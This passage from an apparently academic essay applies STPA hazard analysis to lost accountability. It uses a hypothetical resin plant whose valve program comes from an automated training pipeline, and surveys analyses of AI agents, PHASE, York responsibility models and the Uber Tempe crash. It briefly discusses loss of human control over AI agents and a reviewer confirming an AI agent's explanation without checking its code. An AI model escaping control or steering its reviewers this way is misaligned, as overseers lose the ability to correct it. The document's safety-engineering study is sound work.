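Leveson and Thomas's handbook leaves the list of losses open. Analysts identify the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. If a utility values generating electricity, for example, the loss is "loss of electrical power generation". Management, government regulations or customers may determine which losses to include. A loss should not refer to a component or a specific cause, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not qualify. Leveson's (2019) lecture slides give damage to reputation and "legal entanglements"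 as examples of losses. The slides cite MIL-STD-882, but the E edition's definition of a mishap mentions neither.

| Instrument | Outcomes it counts | Can stakeholders add others? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Injury; damage to health, property or the environment | No |
| ISO 26262 | Injury; damage to health | No |
| MIL-STD-882E | Death, injury, occupational illness; damage to equipment, property or the environment | No; its definitions are mandatory |
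| EU AI Act ("serious incident") | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | No |
| SACE guidance | Injury and death, in its examples of severity | Only through the definition of "sufficiently safe" |
| STPA Handbook | Anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable | Yes |

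If an operator had saved the vessel by opening the valve by hand, there would have been no harm under the three engineering standards, even though the company still could not have told an inspector who approved the program. Under STPA, that inability to answer would have counted as a loss only if someone had put accountability on the list of losses beforehand.

Narrow definitions are reasonable because a certifier can use them to judge when the work is complete, and because companies usually have quality or compliance staff who look after approvals and records. But this division of labour works only if those staff know which approvals matter for safety. At the resin plant, an auditor would have found an approval record with a name in the right field and might not have asked whether the name belonged to a person.

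### What AI analysts have listed

Two published analyses apply STPA to AI agents used inside the companies that develop them. Simon Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, considers a research agent that might leak confidential code. Carlucci and colleagues consider a coding agent that can change its developer's software. Each analysis lists six losses.

| Subject | Mylius | Carlucci and colleagues |
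|---|---|---|
| Secrets | L1: unauthorised loss of intellectual property | L-1: loss of intellectual property or proprietary information |
| Reputation | L3: loss of reputation | L-3: loss of company reputation |
| Money | L4: financial loss | L-4: loss of revenue or shareholder value |
| Law | L5: legal or compliance violation | L-5: loss of regulatory compliance or legal standing |
| Operations | L6: loss of company operational capacity | L-6: loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase |
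| Other | L2: loss of research and development productivity | L-2: loss of integrity regarding ethical standards or safety policies |

Both lists cover organisational losses but not death or injury, whereas the engineering standards count physical harm and leave out most organisational losses. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately excluded loss of life. They regard it as a loss to society, which they place at a higher level than the company, and believe that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to be useful. Mylius notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security.

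Three of Carlucci and colleagues' losses resemble lost accountability, but the resin company could have avoided all three and still had nobody to answer for the new version. The pipeline followed the company's policy of installing any version that passed the tests, so its safety policies kept their integrity (L-2). The law may not have required a named approver, in which case the company kept its legal standing (L-5). Its engineers could have reinstalled the old program within minutes, so people still had control of the software (L-6).

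Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, come closer to counting lost accountability as a loss. They apply STPA to ethical requirements and try the approach on software that shortlists job applicants. They list eight "ethical losses" under transparency, including losing the documentation of an algorithm's outcomes or decisions and losing the ability to explain to users why the system made a particular choice. These cover the record and explanation of a decision, but not who has to answer for it. They treat accountability as a separate principle alongside transparency, fairness and privacy, but work out example losses only for transparency.

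Public bodies may list different losses. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STPA to municipal algorithms and gives wrongful denial of welfare benefits as an example of a loss, one that falls on the claimant rather than the organisation running the system. The paper treats an algorithm's opacity as a hazard because it affects several stakeholders. On this account, a claimant who was correctly refused but could not find out why would have suffered no loss.

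None of these four analyses lists loss of accountability as a loss. Others may, including unpublished company analyses, but it is not a standard entry.

### A loss, a hazard or a cause?

Safety researchers have a similar disagreement about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, attributes to Gomez the view that losing control over an AI is a psychological harm that people should prevent whatever else follows. The more common view is that loss of control creates a hazardous state, and the harm is in its possible consequences. STAMP suggests a third view, that loss of control is a cause.

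The same three answers could be given for accountability. Gomez's argument does not transfer easily, because an inspector who cannot find out who approved a program may feel no distress. But a loss in STPA only has to be unacceptable to a stakeholder, so it need not be a psychological harm, and there is evidence that some people value accountability separately from compensation. Some families of the 737 MAX victims challenged the dismissal of the criminal charge against Boeing even though the deal behind it included more money for them.

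Analysts can use the handbook's three criteria to decide whether lost accountability could be a hazard instead. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and be something to prevent. "The plant is running a program that no identified person has approved" meets the first and third criteria. Whether it meets the second depends on which losses are on the list. If the list includes only injury and damage, the description probably fails, because an unapproved program may be perfectly safe, and bad weather or a power cut would not make it dangerous unless it also had a flaw. If the list includes lost accountability, the description passes, because an inspector asking who approved the program is enough to produce the loss.

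Describing the hazard this way makes it possible to detect before an accident. The resin plant was in that state for nine days before its accident, and anyone who checked the approval record carefully could have found out. Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints by inverting hazards, which here gives "the plant must run only programs that an identified person has approved". They also write constraints for what should happen once a hazard exists. Here, the company must detect that the plant is running an unapproved program and either obtain a proper review or go back to an approved version.

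Lost accountability can also cause a loss. Carlucci and colleagues include "diffusion of responsibility" among the loss scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely. In this scenario, a controller assumes that another controller is handling the problem and becomes less vigilant. The control engineer at the resin plant did this by assuming that the supplier reviewed new versions.

Analysts who treat lost accountability only as a cause will look for it where it could lead to a loss on their list. If that list contains only physical harm, they may overlook an organisation that cannot explain a safe decision, or one that has avoided harm by luck. If they treat lost accountability only as a loss, they may overlook how it contributes to physical accidents.

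The three answers are compatible if each applies to a different thing. At the resin plant, the cause was an unclear duty to review new versions. The hazard was a running program that no identified person had approved. The loss came when the plant manager asked who had approved it and nobody could say. On this reading, E-LENS puts some items in two categories. Its loss of decision documentation is almost the same as the hazard that leads to it, which is not having obtained the documentation. It would be clearer to treat the missing record as the hazard and to count a loss when someone entitled to an explanation could not get one.

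A safety analysis may require some accountability even if its list of losses does not mention it. One of the constraints that Carlucci and colleagues write for the period after a loss applies when automated filters have screened all the information that reached the human controllers. The company must then identify and reassess every decision those people made on the filtered information, and reverse any action they would not have taken with all the information. To do that, it needs a record of who decided what.

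### Objections to listing it

The handbook lets analysts rank losses without giving them values, so a company can count lost accountability as a loss and still put deaths first. This answers the objection that safety engineers, who work with limited budgets, have no formula for how many missing approvals are as bad as one fatal accident. MIL-STD-882E already goes much further in comparing different kinds of loss, since it places a death in the same category as a $10 million loss.

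Combining the two kinds of loss in a single risk score could still cause trouble. MIL-STD-882E sets risk levels by combining severity with probability, so a negligible but frequent mishap and a catastrophic but improbable one are both medium risks. If the resin company graded each unapproved release as negligible, and every release was unapproved, the problem would have the same risk level as an improbable explosion. Managers who started with the cheapest medium risks might then fix the approval form first. A company can avoid this by ranking lost accountability separately. It can also postpone the ranking, as Carlucci and colleagues do because they lack the incident data needed to estimate severity and likelihood.

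A ranking also helps when the two aims conflict. Suppose the supplier finds a flaw that could make the reactor explode and has a corrected program ready, but the approver is on a flight. A strict approval rule would leave the dangerous version in place. A company that ranks deaths above accountability can install the correction at once, as long as it has decided in advance who will be accountable for emergency releases.

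A more serious worry is that listing lost accountability as a loss would protect the company and not the public. All six of Mylius's losses belong to the AI company, and three of them (fines and lawsuits, legal violations, and a public impression that the company acted irresponsibly) are partly how a company experiences being held to account. A company that hid its part in an accident might avoid all three for a while. Cruise's incomplete account of its collision delayed scrutiny, although the company faced consequences later. An analysis that counted only the company's losses could therefore make concealment look like a safety measure.

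This objection applies to lists that only the company has written. The handbook allows any loss that is unacceptable to a stakeholder, so a regulator, a patient or a neighbour of the plant can contribute one. The wording then has to identify who is owed the explanation. "Loss of the ability to account to the safety regulator for changes to the plant's controls" describes failing someone outside the company, and hiding evidence would make that failure worse.

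Even under that wording, the resin company could make a junior engineer who has no access to the test results and no power to refuse sign each release. Its records would then contain a human name, and the engineer would have become a liability sink. To prevent this, the constraint must also require that the approver have the goal, authority, information and understanding that Thomas lists as conditions for controlling anything.

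Long lists can also draw attention away from the most dangerous problems. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help apply a modified form of STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They looked for indirect stakeholders as well as users, and identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They then merged the hazards into 50, still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend as a rule of thumb.

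One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails during dangerous conditions, which could kill someone. Hong and colleagues instead chose to work in detail on poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They were demonstrating a method and did not claim that these three hazards were the worst. But a busy team facing 50 hazards could easily make the same choice for worse reasons.

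Adding one loss rather than 145, however, need not lengthen the list of hazards much. In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, every hazard that threatens the integrity of safety policies also threatens legal standing, and all eight hazards threaten reputation. Lost accountability would probably share many of these hazards, though it might add a new one, a safety decision with no named owner. Carlucci and colleagues did find control actions without a named owner in published documents, but they used a separate method that checks a governance plan for missing parts. STPA traces each result back to one or more losses, so a team that wants to deal with threats to life first can set the other results aside without deleting them.

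A company may still decide not to count lost accountability as a loss, perhaps because its compliance department already handles accountability. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to document any losses they explicitly exclude. An inspector could then see that the company had considered the question, and could ask the compliance department whether it knew it was responsible for accountability.

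## How is lost accountability traced through a hazard analysis?

A company that counts lost accountability as a loss can analyse it with the same four STPA steps it uses for an explosion. Its analysts define losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. The hypothetical resin plant can illustrate these steps, though a real analysis would need chemists and cover many more hazards.

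Suppose the company's engineers do the analysis a year before the accident, while the supplier is still designing the training pipeline. Leveson and Thomas (2018) cite a 1984 report which claimed that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions while a system is still a concept, and that changing them later can be enormously expensive. For example, it costs little to design a pipeline that saves its training data, but nobody can retrieve data that the pipeline has overwritten.

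### Step 1: Losses and hazards

The engineers agree on three losses with the plant's management, its staff and the safety regulator:

- L-1: death or injury
- L-2: damage to the plant
- L-3: loss of organisational accountability to the regulator for changes to the plant's controls

They then write two hazards and note which losses each could lead to:

- H-1: The reactor is above its safe temperature (L-1, L-2).
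- H-2: The plant is running a version of the valve program that has no identifiable approver or no usable record (L-3).

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because hazards are supposed to define that word. They also advise against naming a faulty part, because "the cooling valve is stuck" would draw attention away from other causes of overheating, such as low water pressure. For the same reason, H-2 does not mention the approval form. The form had an entry on the night of the accident, but it was the name of a software account.

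H-2 combines two conditions, so the engineers divide it into two sub-hazards, an optional step in the handbook. Under H-2.1, no identified person has approved the version. Under H-2.2, nobody can retrieve its training data, its test results and the reasons for approving it. Either can occur alone. A manager might approve a version after the pipeline has deleted its test results. Athanor, the system in which AI agents trained a language model, kept thorough records but did not require anyone to approve experiments.

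### Step 2: The control structure

The engineers draw the controllers in order of authority, with the regulator at the top.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Sets rules; grants or withdraws the permit | Incident reports; notices of changes |
| Plant manager | The control engineer; the supplier, through its contract | Assigns duties; sets the approval procedure | Status reports; audits |
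| Control engineer | The training pipeline | Approves, rejects or withdraws a version | Test results; a list of the situations tested |
| Training pipeline | The valve program | Selects data; trains and installs a version | Operating logs; test scores |
| Valve program | The cooling circuit | Supplies or stops cooling water | Readings from two temperature sensors |

An operator can also open the valve by hand. The handbook allows control actions to skip levels like this.

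The engineers start from each controller's responsibilities and work out what feedback it needs to fulfil them. The control engineer is responsible for approving new versions, and can only do so sensibly by knowing which situations the tests covered. The pipeline therefore has to report those situations as well as whether the tests passed.

The supplier's role is harder to decide. If both the supplier and the control engineer can approve a version, they are parallel controllers. Leveson and Thomas note that parallel controllers can act quickly, but each may assume the other is dealing with a problem. A single chain of command makes duties clearer but may slow the response. The company's engineers decide that speed matters little for routine releases, so they give the control engineer the decision and limit the supplier to advising. Nobody had made this choice before the accident in the original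 story.

Analysts have often left training out of the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. All but two modelled only the system's operation after deployment. Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, an extension that adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying a model. They argue that the root cause of a machine-learning failure may lie in any of these stages, where an analyst who studies only operation cannot find it. At the resin plant, such an analyst's diagram would have no place for the decision to install a new version.

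### Step 3: Unsafe control actions

The engineers consider four ways in which each control action could lead to a hazard. In the table, D stands for the decision controller and T for the training controller.

| How the action is unsafe | Valve program: supply cooling water | Training pipeline: train and install a version |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | D-1: Supplies no water while the reaction is heating the vessel towards its limit (H-1) | T-1: Does not install an approved correction while the running version has a known overheating flaw (H-1) |
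| Provided | D-2: Supplies full cooling while operators are adding ingredients (H-1) | T-2: Installs a version that no identified person has approved (H-2) |
| Provided too early, too late or in the wrong order | D-3: Starts cooling after the reaction has begun to release heat faster than the water can remove it (H-1) | T-3: Installs a version before saving its training data and test results (H-2) |
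| Stopped too soon or continued too long | D-4: Stops cooling while the reaction is still releasing heat (H-1) | T-4: Continues training after the control engineer has reviewed the version (H-1, H-2) |

Cooling can lead to overheating, as in D-2, because ingredients in a cold vessel may build up without reacting and later react all at once. T-4 is a problem because the plant would install a program that differs from the one the control engineer reviewed. The record would contain the engineer's name and a real review, but the review would not cover the installed program.

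Each entry describes the true state, not the controller's information about it, so T-2 applies even if the pipeline's database shows an approval. The engineers also keep entries for which the plant already has a safeguard, because STPA is a worst-case analysis. A pressure relief valve might protect the vessel after D-1, but it might be too small. A quarterly audit might catch T-2, but by then the plant could have been running the unapproved version for three months.

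People can take unsafe control actions too, and the same four questions apply to them. The control engineer might approve a version without access to its test results, perhaps because the supplier treats them as confidential. The record would then name an approver but contain no usable reasons, which is H-2.2.

Leveson and Thomas require every unsafe control action to link to at least one hazard. If an analyst finds an important unsafe control action that links to none, the list may be missing a hazard. This check gives analysts who forgot about accountability a second chance to include it. Analysts who listed only physical losses might still notice T-2, realise that the unapproved version could work perfectly, and ask why its installation bothered them. But the check works only if somebody writes T-2 down, and a team thinking only about temperature may never do so.

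### Step 4: Loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a correct command could fail to have its effect. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake is to list separate causes, such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", without working out how they combine. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes according to where the control loop goes wrong:

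1. The controller gives a bad command although its feedback is correct.
2. The feedback does not show the true state of the process.
3. The controller acts correctly, but the process receives a different command or none.
4. The process receives the right command but behaves wrongly.

The Mars Polar Lander, whose working sensors signalled a landing in mid-air, is an example of the second class.

The engineers develop a scenario for D-1 in the valve program. Resin hardens on one of the two sensors, which then reads too low. The program's training included no cases in which the sensors disagreed, and its temperature estimate follows the low reading. It keeps the valve shut while the vessel heats. The scenario combines bad feedback with a flawed process model, so cleaning the sensor and retraining the program would each fix only part of the problem.

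Even a correct command may not start the flow of water, because the valve could stick or the pressure could drop. If the plant does not measure the flow, the program may record that cooling has started while the vessel continues to heat up. Leveson and Thomas say that assuming an earlier command worked is a common flaw, and they cite an accident in which people made this mistake. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, in a crosswind, that its switches did not register weight on the wheels, so the software prevented the engines from reversing thrust. Expecting reverse thrust as usual, the pilots increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

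For the training pipeline, the engineers develop a scenario for T-2. The supplier's server automatically sends a receipt for each new version. The pipeline stores the receipt in the approval record, under the name of the software account that sent it. Before installing a version, the pipeline checks that the record contains an entry. It finds the receipt, registers the version as approved and installs it. The receipt is poor feedback because it would look the same whether or not anyone had reviewed the version. The pipeline's process model is also wrong because it treats any entry as an approval.

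Suppose the control engineer notices the mistake and orders a return to the previous version. The plant's computer loads a different version only when it restarts, and nobody restarts it until the next maintenance shutdown. Until then, the engineer's record shows the previous version while the plant runs the new one. Every component has met its specification, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

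### Constraints that prevent, detect and recover

The engineers turn these results into requirements by inverting each hazard and adding constraints for what must happen if it occurs anyway. Carlucci and colleagues do this for AI companies. One hazard is that safeguards do not match the abilities of the AI model in use. The first constraint requires the safeguards to match at all times. The second requires the company to detect any mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can cover.

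For the resin plant, it helps to separate detection from recovery, since different people may have to do them.

| Level | H-1: overheating | H-2: no identifiable approver or usable record |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The reactor must stay below its safe temperature. | The plant must run only versions that an identified person has approved and whose data, tests and reasons the company can retrieve. |
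| Detect | If the reactor exceeds that temperature, operators must find out while they can still stop the reaction. | If the plant runs any other version, the control engineer must find out within one shift. |
| Recover | Operators must then stop the reaction and clear people from the area. | The company must then obtain a review, or return to an approved version that is at least as safe, and record how long the gap lasted. |

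Leveson and Thomas warn against building a particular solution into a constraint at this stage. "Every release must have a signature" does this, and the company could satisfy it by asking someone to sign without reading. Inverting the unsafe control actions gives more specific rules for each controller. Inverting T-4, for example, gives the rule that the pipeline must not change a version after the control engineer has reviewed it.

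The company can only partly recover from H-2. The plant can replace an unapproved version within minutes, but a new approval cannot undo the days the plant ran without one. A company that wants to remain accountable would record and explain the gap, whereas backdating the approval would deceive the regulator. If the pipeline has deleted the test results, the engineers can repeat the tests, but they cannot show what anyone knew at release. The company therefore has to rely mainly on preventing gaps and losses in its records.

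The second hazard, H-2, requires correction even if the reactor never overheats. If the engineers had listed only L-1 and L-2, they would have dropped H-2, and T-2 and T-3 with it. They might still have required approvals to prevent overheating, but a manager could then have removed the approval step to save time, arguing that unapproved versions had run for a year without trouble. Once L-3 is on the list, the approval rule traces back to the regulator's need for an answer, so a good temperature record is not a reason to abolish it.

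Adding L-3 might not have saved the vessel, because the control engineer could have approved the same faulty version after reading test results that left out disagreeing sensors. The company would have learned to test for disagreeing sensors from the scenario for D-1. With L-3, though, the company would have discovered the missing approval during the first shift, and the plant manager would have had someone to ask after the accident.

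### PHASE and accountability chains

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI systems and called the result PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They developed it through three case studies:

- A regression model in the Netherlands estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies, so that doctors can order tests sooner.
- A reinforcement learning system under development in Canada sets insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose.
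- Artists use text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos.

The steps carried over with adjustments. In the first step, Rismani and colleagues counted injury, performance losses such as time and reputation, and social losses such as privacy and creativity. They did not list accountability as a loss in any of the three cases. They drew the system boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model rather than the model itself, because developers can choose data and designs but have little control over what a model learns.

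In the second step, they found that an AI system's place in the control structure can depend on the organisation's rules. If doctors are free to ignore a sepsis alert, the alert is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alert is a control action and the warning system sits above the doctor in the diagram. After a misdiagnosis, a hospital that required doctors to follow the alert could hardly claim that the doctor made the decision alone, and the diagram would make that claim harder to defend.

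The insulin study had separate control structures for operation and design. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in operation, all involving too much or too little insulin. In the design loop, a human developer chose the reward, the simulated patients and when to evaluate the model. In one loss scenario, the reward favoured quick falls in blood sugar at the expense of the patient's long-term health. At the resin plant, an automated pipeline makes some of the developer's choices, so an analyst would have to add another controller between the developer and the trained program.

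Rismani and colleagues also added a class of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. The resin plant's accident fits this class well, since the pipeline produced a new version but the tests stayed the same.

They claim that PHASE creates traceable "accountability chains" between a harm and the people who can reduce it. If the sepsis alert contributes to a misdiagnosis, an analyst can trace the scenario back through the control structure. The cause may be a gap in the data that nobody reported to the model's developers, a weakness in the model, or a doctor who did not understand the alert. The analyst can also show when two of these combined to cause the harm.

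Such a chain is useful for showing who had control, but it does not establish other parts of accountability, such as who must explain the misdiagnosis, to whom, and what happens if the explanation is poor. Rismani and colleagues based the claim on their own reflections on the case studies and did not test whether anyone could use a chain to get an answer after real harm.

A chain can also end because the diagram leaves someone out. One loss scenario in the sepsis study was that the hospital might anonymise its data inadequately, but the diagram for data collection omitted the people who ensure that researchers follow the privacy rules. It also showed separate teams for collecting and processing data, although the same people did both jobs. Simplifications like these are reasonable in a first draft, and refining the diagrams is part of PHASE. To trace accountability, however, analysts have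 to keep refining them until each box corresponds to people an investigator could find.

### Differences between analysts

Two competent teams could analyse the resin plant and reach different results. One might treat the supplier as a controller inside the system boundary, with a duty to review new versions, while the other might treat it as part of the environment and never ask what it reviews. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly find different control structures and hazards, and describe their own findings as one defensible application of the method. In their view, STPA makes such judgements open to inspection but does not eliminate them.

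Thomas's four classes of scenario are partly an attempt to reduce this variation. According to Thomas, the approach depends less on who does the analysis and, in eight years of trials, has always found scenarios that earlier analyses had missed, but it has more rules and takes longer to learn. Thomas developed and teaches the method, and the slides containing these claims include no measurements of how often separate teams agree. Finding additional scenarios also does not show that none remain.

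Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, chosen for their different backgrounds, compare their lists. In their study, the lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors and subject experts checked them. Carlucci and colleagues used one instance of a language model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

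Disagreement about a control structure can reveal a gap in accountability. If the resin company had asked its control engineer and its supplier to draw the structure separately, each would have drawn the approval arrow starting from the other. A single skilled analyst, working from the contract alone, might have produced a tidier diagram and missed that each party expected the other to give approval. Treating all variation between diagrams as error and averaging it away would therefore be a mistake.

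### Completed analyses and safe systems

Kroll and colleagues warn of organisations that carry out risk-management activities as an end in themselves, so that the activities no longer reduce risk. A company may, for example, finish its hazard analysis, file it and conclude that the plant is safe. Kroll and colleagues add that incentives can lead to a loss of accountability by shifting effort from assessing risk to improving features.

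Even people who look for a specific danger can miss it. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model whose developers were explicitly concerned about bias. The model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An STPA might have listed "the system underestimates some patients' needs" as a hazard without anyone realising that using cost to measure illness would cause it.

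Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. They also report that in some cases only STPA identified the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. These results are a good reason to prefer STPA to those methods, although the people reporting them developed STPA. The comparisons reveal little about how much STPA misses, because they leave out any scenario that no method found.

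A hazard analysis can also become inaccurate when the system in operation drifts from the design that was analyzed. Carlucci and colleagues supplemented STPA with FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed. In one of their patterns, a company gradually adds exceptions to its permissions, removes monitoring rules that have not caught anything, and leaves its review requirements unchanged as the workload grows. In another, a reviewer reads an AI agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and ends up confirming the explanation. They derived these patterns from public documents and have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice.

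Both patterns could affect the resin plant. After approving 40 versions without incident, the control engineer might start reading only the pipeline's summary of the test results. The record would contain a name, a date and a reason for each release, and the plant would appear to satisfy every constraint on H-2. If the next version failed, the engineer who approved it would be unable to explain why it had seemed safe.

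Carlucci and colleagues recommend measuring how controls work over time to detect this kind of decline, for example by comparing the number of changes with reviewers' capacity and checking a sample of the reviews. The resin company could track how many versions the engineer reviews and rejects each month and how long each review takes. A rejection rate of zero might mean that the pipeline is excellent or that the engineer has stopped checking, and the company would have to examine some reviews to find out.

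The company should also repeat the analysis when the control structure changes. Routine retraining doesn't change the structure, so it doesn't require a new analysis. But if the supplier lets the pipeline write its own tests, the control engineer will receive feedback that the controlled system has produced about itself, and the old analysis will no longer describe the plant.

STPA leaves the choice of approver to the company. Either the control engineer or a specialist at the supplier could satisfy the constraint on H-2. The engineer knows the reactor better, while the specialist may know more about what the pipeline's tests don't cover.

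## How can responsibility be assigned before a failure?

After the resin company has chosen between the control engineer and the supplier's specialist, it needs to record the choice where both will see it. Many engineering projects use a RACI matrix, a table with tasks down the side and people across the top. Each cell shows whether a person is responsible for the task (does the work), accountable for it (answers for the result), consulted beforehand or informed afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence asks for one in a project's safety plan. The now-archived *Guidance Sheet SMP03/G/02* (2007), from DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, contains a simple example.

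| Task | Project team leader | Project safety manager | Independent safety auditor | Contractor's safety engineer | Equipment user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the safety case | A | R | I | R | I |
| Endorse the safety case | A | I | R | I | I |
| Administer the hazard log | A | I | – | R | – |
| Prepare safety requirements | A | R | – | R | C |

Each task has one person who answers for it, so an inspector would know where to start. The UK Ministry of Defence also wants a first version of the chart when a project sets up its safety organisation, before the full plan exists. If the resin company had included a row for "approve new versions" that early, it would have had to name someone or leave the row visibly blank.

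Two people in the example are responsible for preparing the safety case, but the chart does not show how they divide the work. The resin plant's engineer and supplier could have shared a row in the same way, each believing that the other did the reviews. The team leader is accountable for all four tasks, but an "A" does not show whether the leader has the time, information or power to influence them. Ryan and colleagues at York consider RACI charts inadequate for machine learning's complex supply chains and for establishing legal liability.

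Aviation regulators require one senior person to answer for the whole organisation. Under European Union rules, an airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can finance and carry out its activities as those rules require. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls this person the "accountable executive". The financial authority matters because a safety manager who wants a second reviewer may be unable to pay for one, but an accountable manager can hardly claim the same.

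An accountable executive who heads a large airline will not have reviewed a particular software update, so investigators still have to find the person who did. A company can also appoint the executive before anyone knows what the role covers. ICAO's *SMS Implementation Project Gantt Chart*, a sample schedule for setting up a safety management system, allows one day for identifying the accountable executive, at the start of a 328-day planning phase. The company describes its own system only after identifying the executive.

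### The York responsibility models

The York group's alternative is a diagram called a responsibility model. It consists of statements of the form "Actor is responsible for Occurrence", each labelled with a type of responsibility. For example, an automated driving system has role responsibility for driving while it is switched on. The diagram has three kinds of element:

- An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system, and each of these has its own symbol. The label "1..N" marks a group whose members the analysts cannot list individually.
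- An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, drawn as a rectangle. An asterisk shows that it belongs to an AI actor.
- A resource is something that actors produce or use, such as a warning or a database, drawn with the flow-chart symbol for a document.

Arrows connect these elements. The most important kind means "responsible for" and specifies the type of responsibility. Others show that an actor uses a resource, that one party is subordinate to another, or that two elements are more loosely associated. Resources matter because people who never meet can affect each other through them. For example, a nurse who leaves a field blank in a patient's record may influence a program that an engineer trains years later.

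*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes how to build a model. A team of specialists lists the people, institutions and AI systems that take part in operation, along with what they produce and use, and their legal duties. The team then works back to the people who developed those things, decides which type of responsibility each arrow represents, and draws the diagram. This initial model shows the duties as planned.

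The analysts then use guidewords to ask how each occurrence or resource could fall short. This technique comes from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) in the process industries, where "too much" might prompt an engineer to ask what happens if too much of a chemical enters a vessel. The York guidewords apply the same technique to people's duties. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

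| Guideword | Meaning | Example at the resin plant |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, partial | The occurrence does not fully meet its requirements | The tests leave out disagreeing sensors |
| Misassigned | The duty belongs to an unsuitable actor | A shift operator with no programming experience reviews the code |
| Overloaded | An actor has too many tasks, or tasks that are too burdensome | One engineer reviews every version for six plants |
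| Duplicated, conflicting | Several actors do the same or similar things | The supplier approves a version that the plant has rejected |
| Missing | The occurrence does not happen | Nobody reviews the new version |
| Early, late, out of order | The timing causes a problem | The review takes place after installation |
| Incorrect | Something else is wrong with it | The engineer reviews last month's version by mistake |

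In the second, "analysed" model, the analysts add the guideword to each occurrence that fell short and reconsider the arrows, which may change from role responsibility to causal responsibility, answerability or legal liability. If the engineer did the review properly, the arrow can stay the same, even if somebody else's mistake led to an accident.

An AI system can be responsible for a failure only in the sense of having helped cause it. In the York group's simplest example, an AI system warns a safety driver about pedestrians too late, the driver intervenes too late, and a collision follows. The driver is answerable for the late intervention, although the AI system contributed to it. The system has no agency, so nobody can ask it to justify the late warning, and analysts have to extend the responsibility diagram to whoever designed it, tested it or supplied its data.

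This rule is an assumption of the method, not a result derived from the models. Ryan and colleagues mention a proposal to program AI systems to be responsible themselves, but reply that nobody knows a practical way to do it. The rule keeps analysts from ending their search at the machine, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find a responsible person.

### The Tempe model

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Uber crash in Tempe, drawing on the NTSB's investigation, Uber's safety report and an academic study by Carl Macrae. Their initial model places the federal road safety regulator above Uber, although submitting a safety assessment to it was voluntary. Uber's duties included analysing risks, developing the driving system, and training and monitoring its drivers. The driving system was supposed to warn of a collision, and the driver was supposed to watch the road and intervene.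 Uber also had a moral obligation to maintain a just safety culture.

In the analysed model, the warning is late, and both Uber's risk assessment and the driver's monitoring are insufficient. The driving system is only a cause, while Uber is answerable as an institution and the driver is answerable for her poor monitoring and late intervention. Her conviction for endangerment is shown in a separate box.

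The arrows show how these shortcomings connect. The risk assessment was a poor source of safety requirements for the driving system, which then warned the driver too late. An earlier warning would have given her more time and counteracted her complacency. Ryan and colleagues conclude that other people's shortcomings increased the burden of risk on the driver and made her more likely to become a liability sink.

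The NTSB had already established most of these facts, so the model mainly organises them, but it makes one gap easy to see. The public documents name no individuals, so the arrow from the risk assessment ends at a symbol for Uber as a whole, and an investigator would have to ask the company who approved the assessment. The 2024 paper also lists legal outcomes, and it marks four of Uber's shortcomings "not tested" because the company settled the civil case.

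The two versions of the model differ on Uber's responsibility for its weak risk analysis. According to Macrae, the company was under pressure to deliver because people feared for its survival, and staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. In 2024 the York group reasoned that the weak analysis may therefore not have been voluntary, and gave Uber only causal responsibility. In the later version Uber is answerable. The later label seems right because Uber allowed this pressure, which makes it a poor excuse for the company even if it might excuse an engineer.

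Much the same team, studying the same accident, assigned different labels after changing its account of moral responsibility. This matters in practice because a party that is only a cause does not have to justify anything. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they still need criteria for deciding whether an actor is answerable or merely a cause.

### The diabetes model

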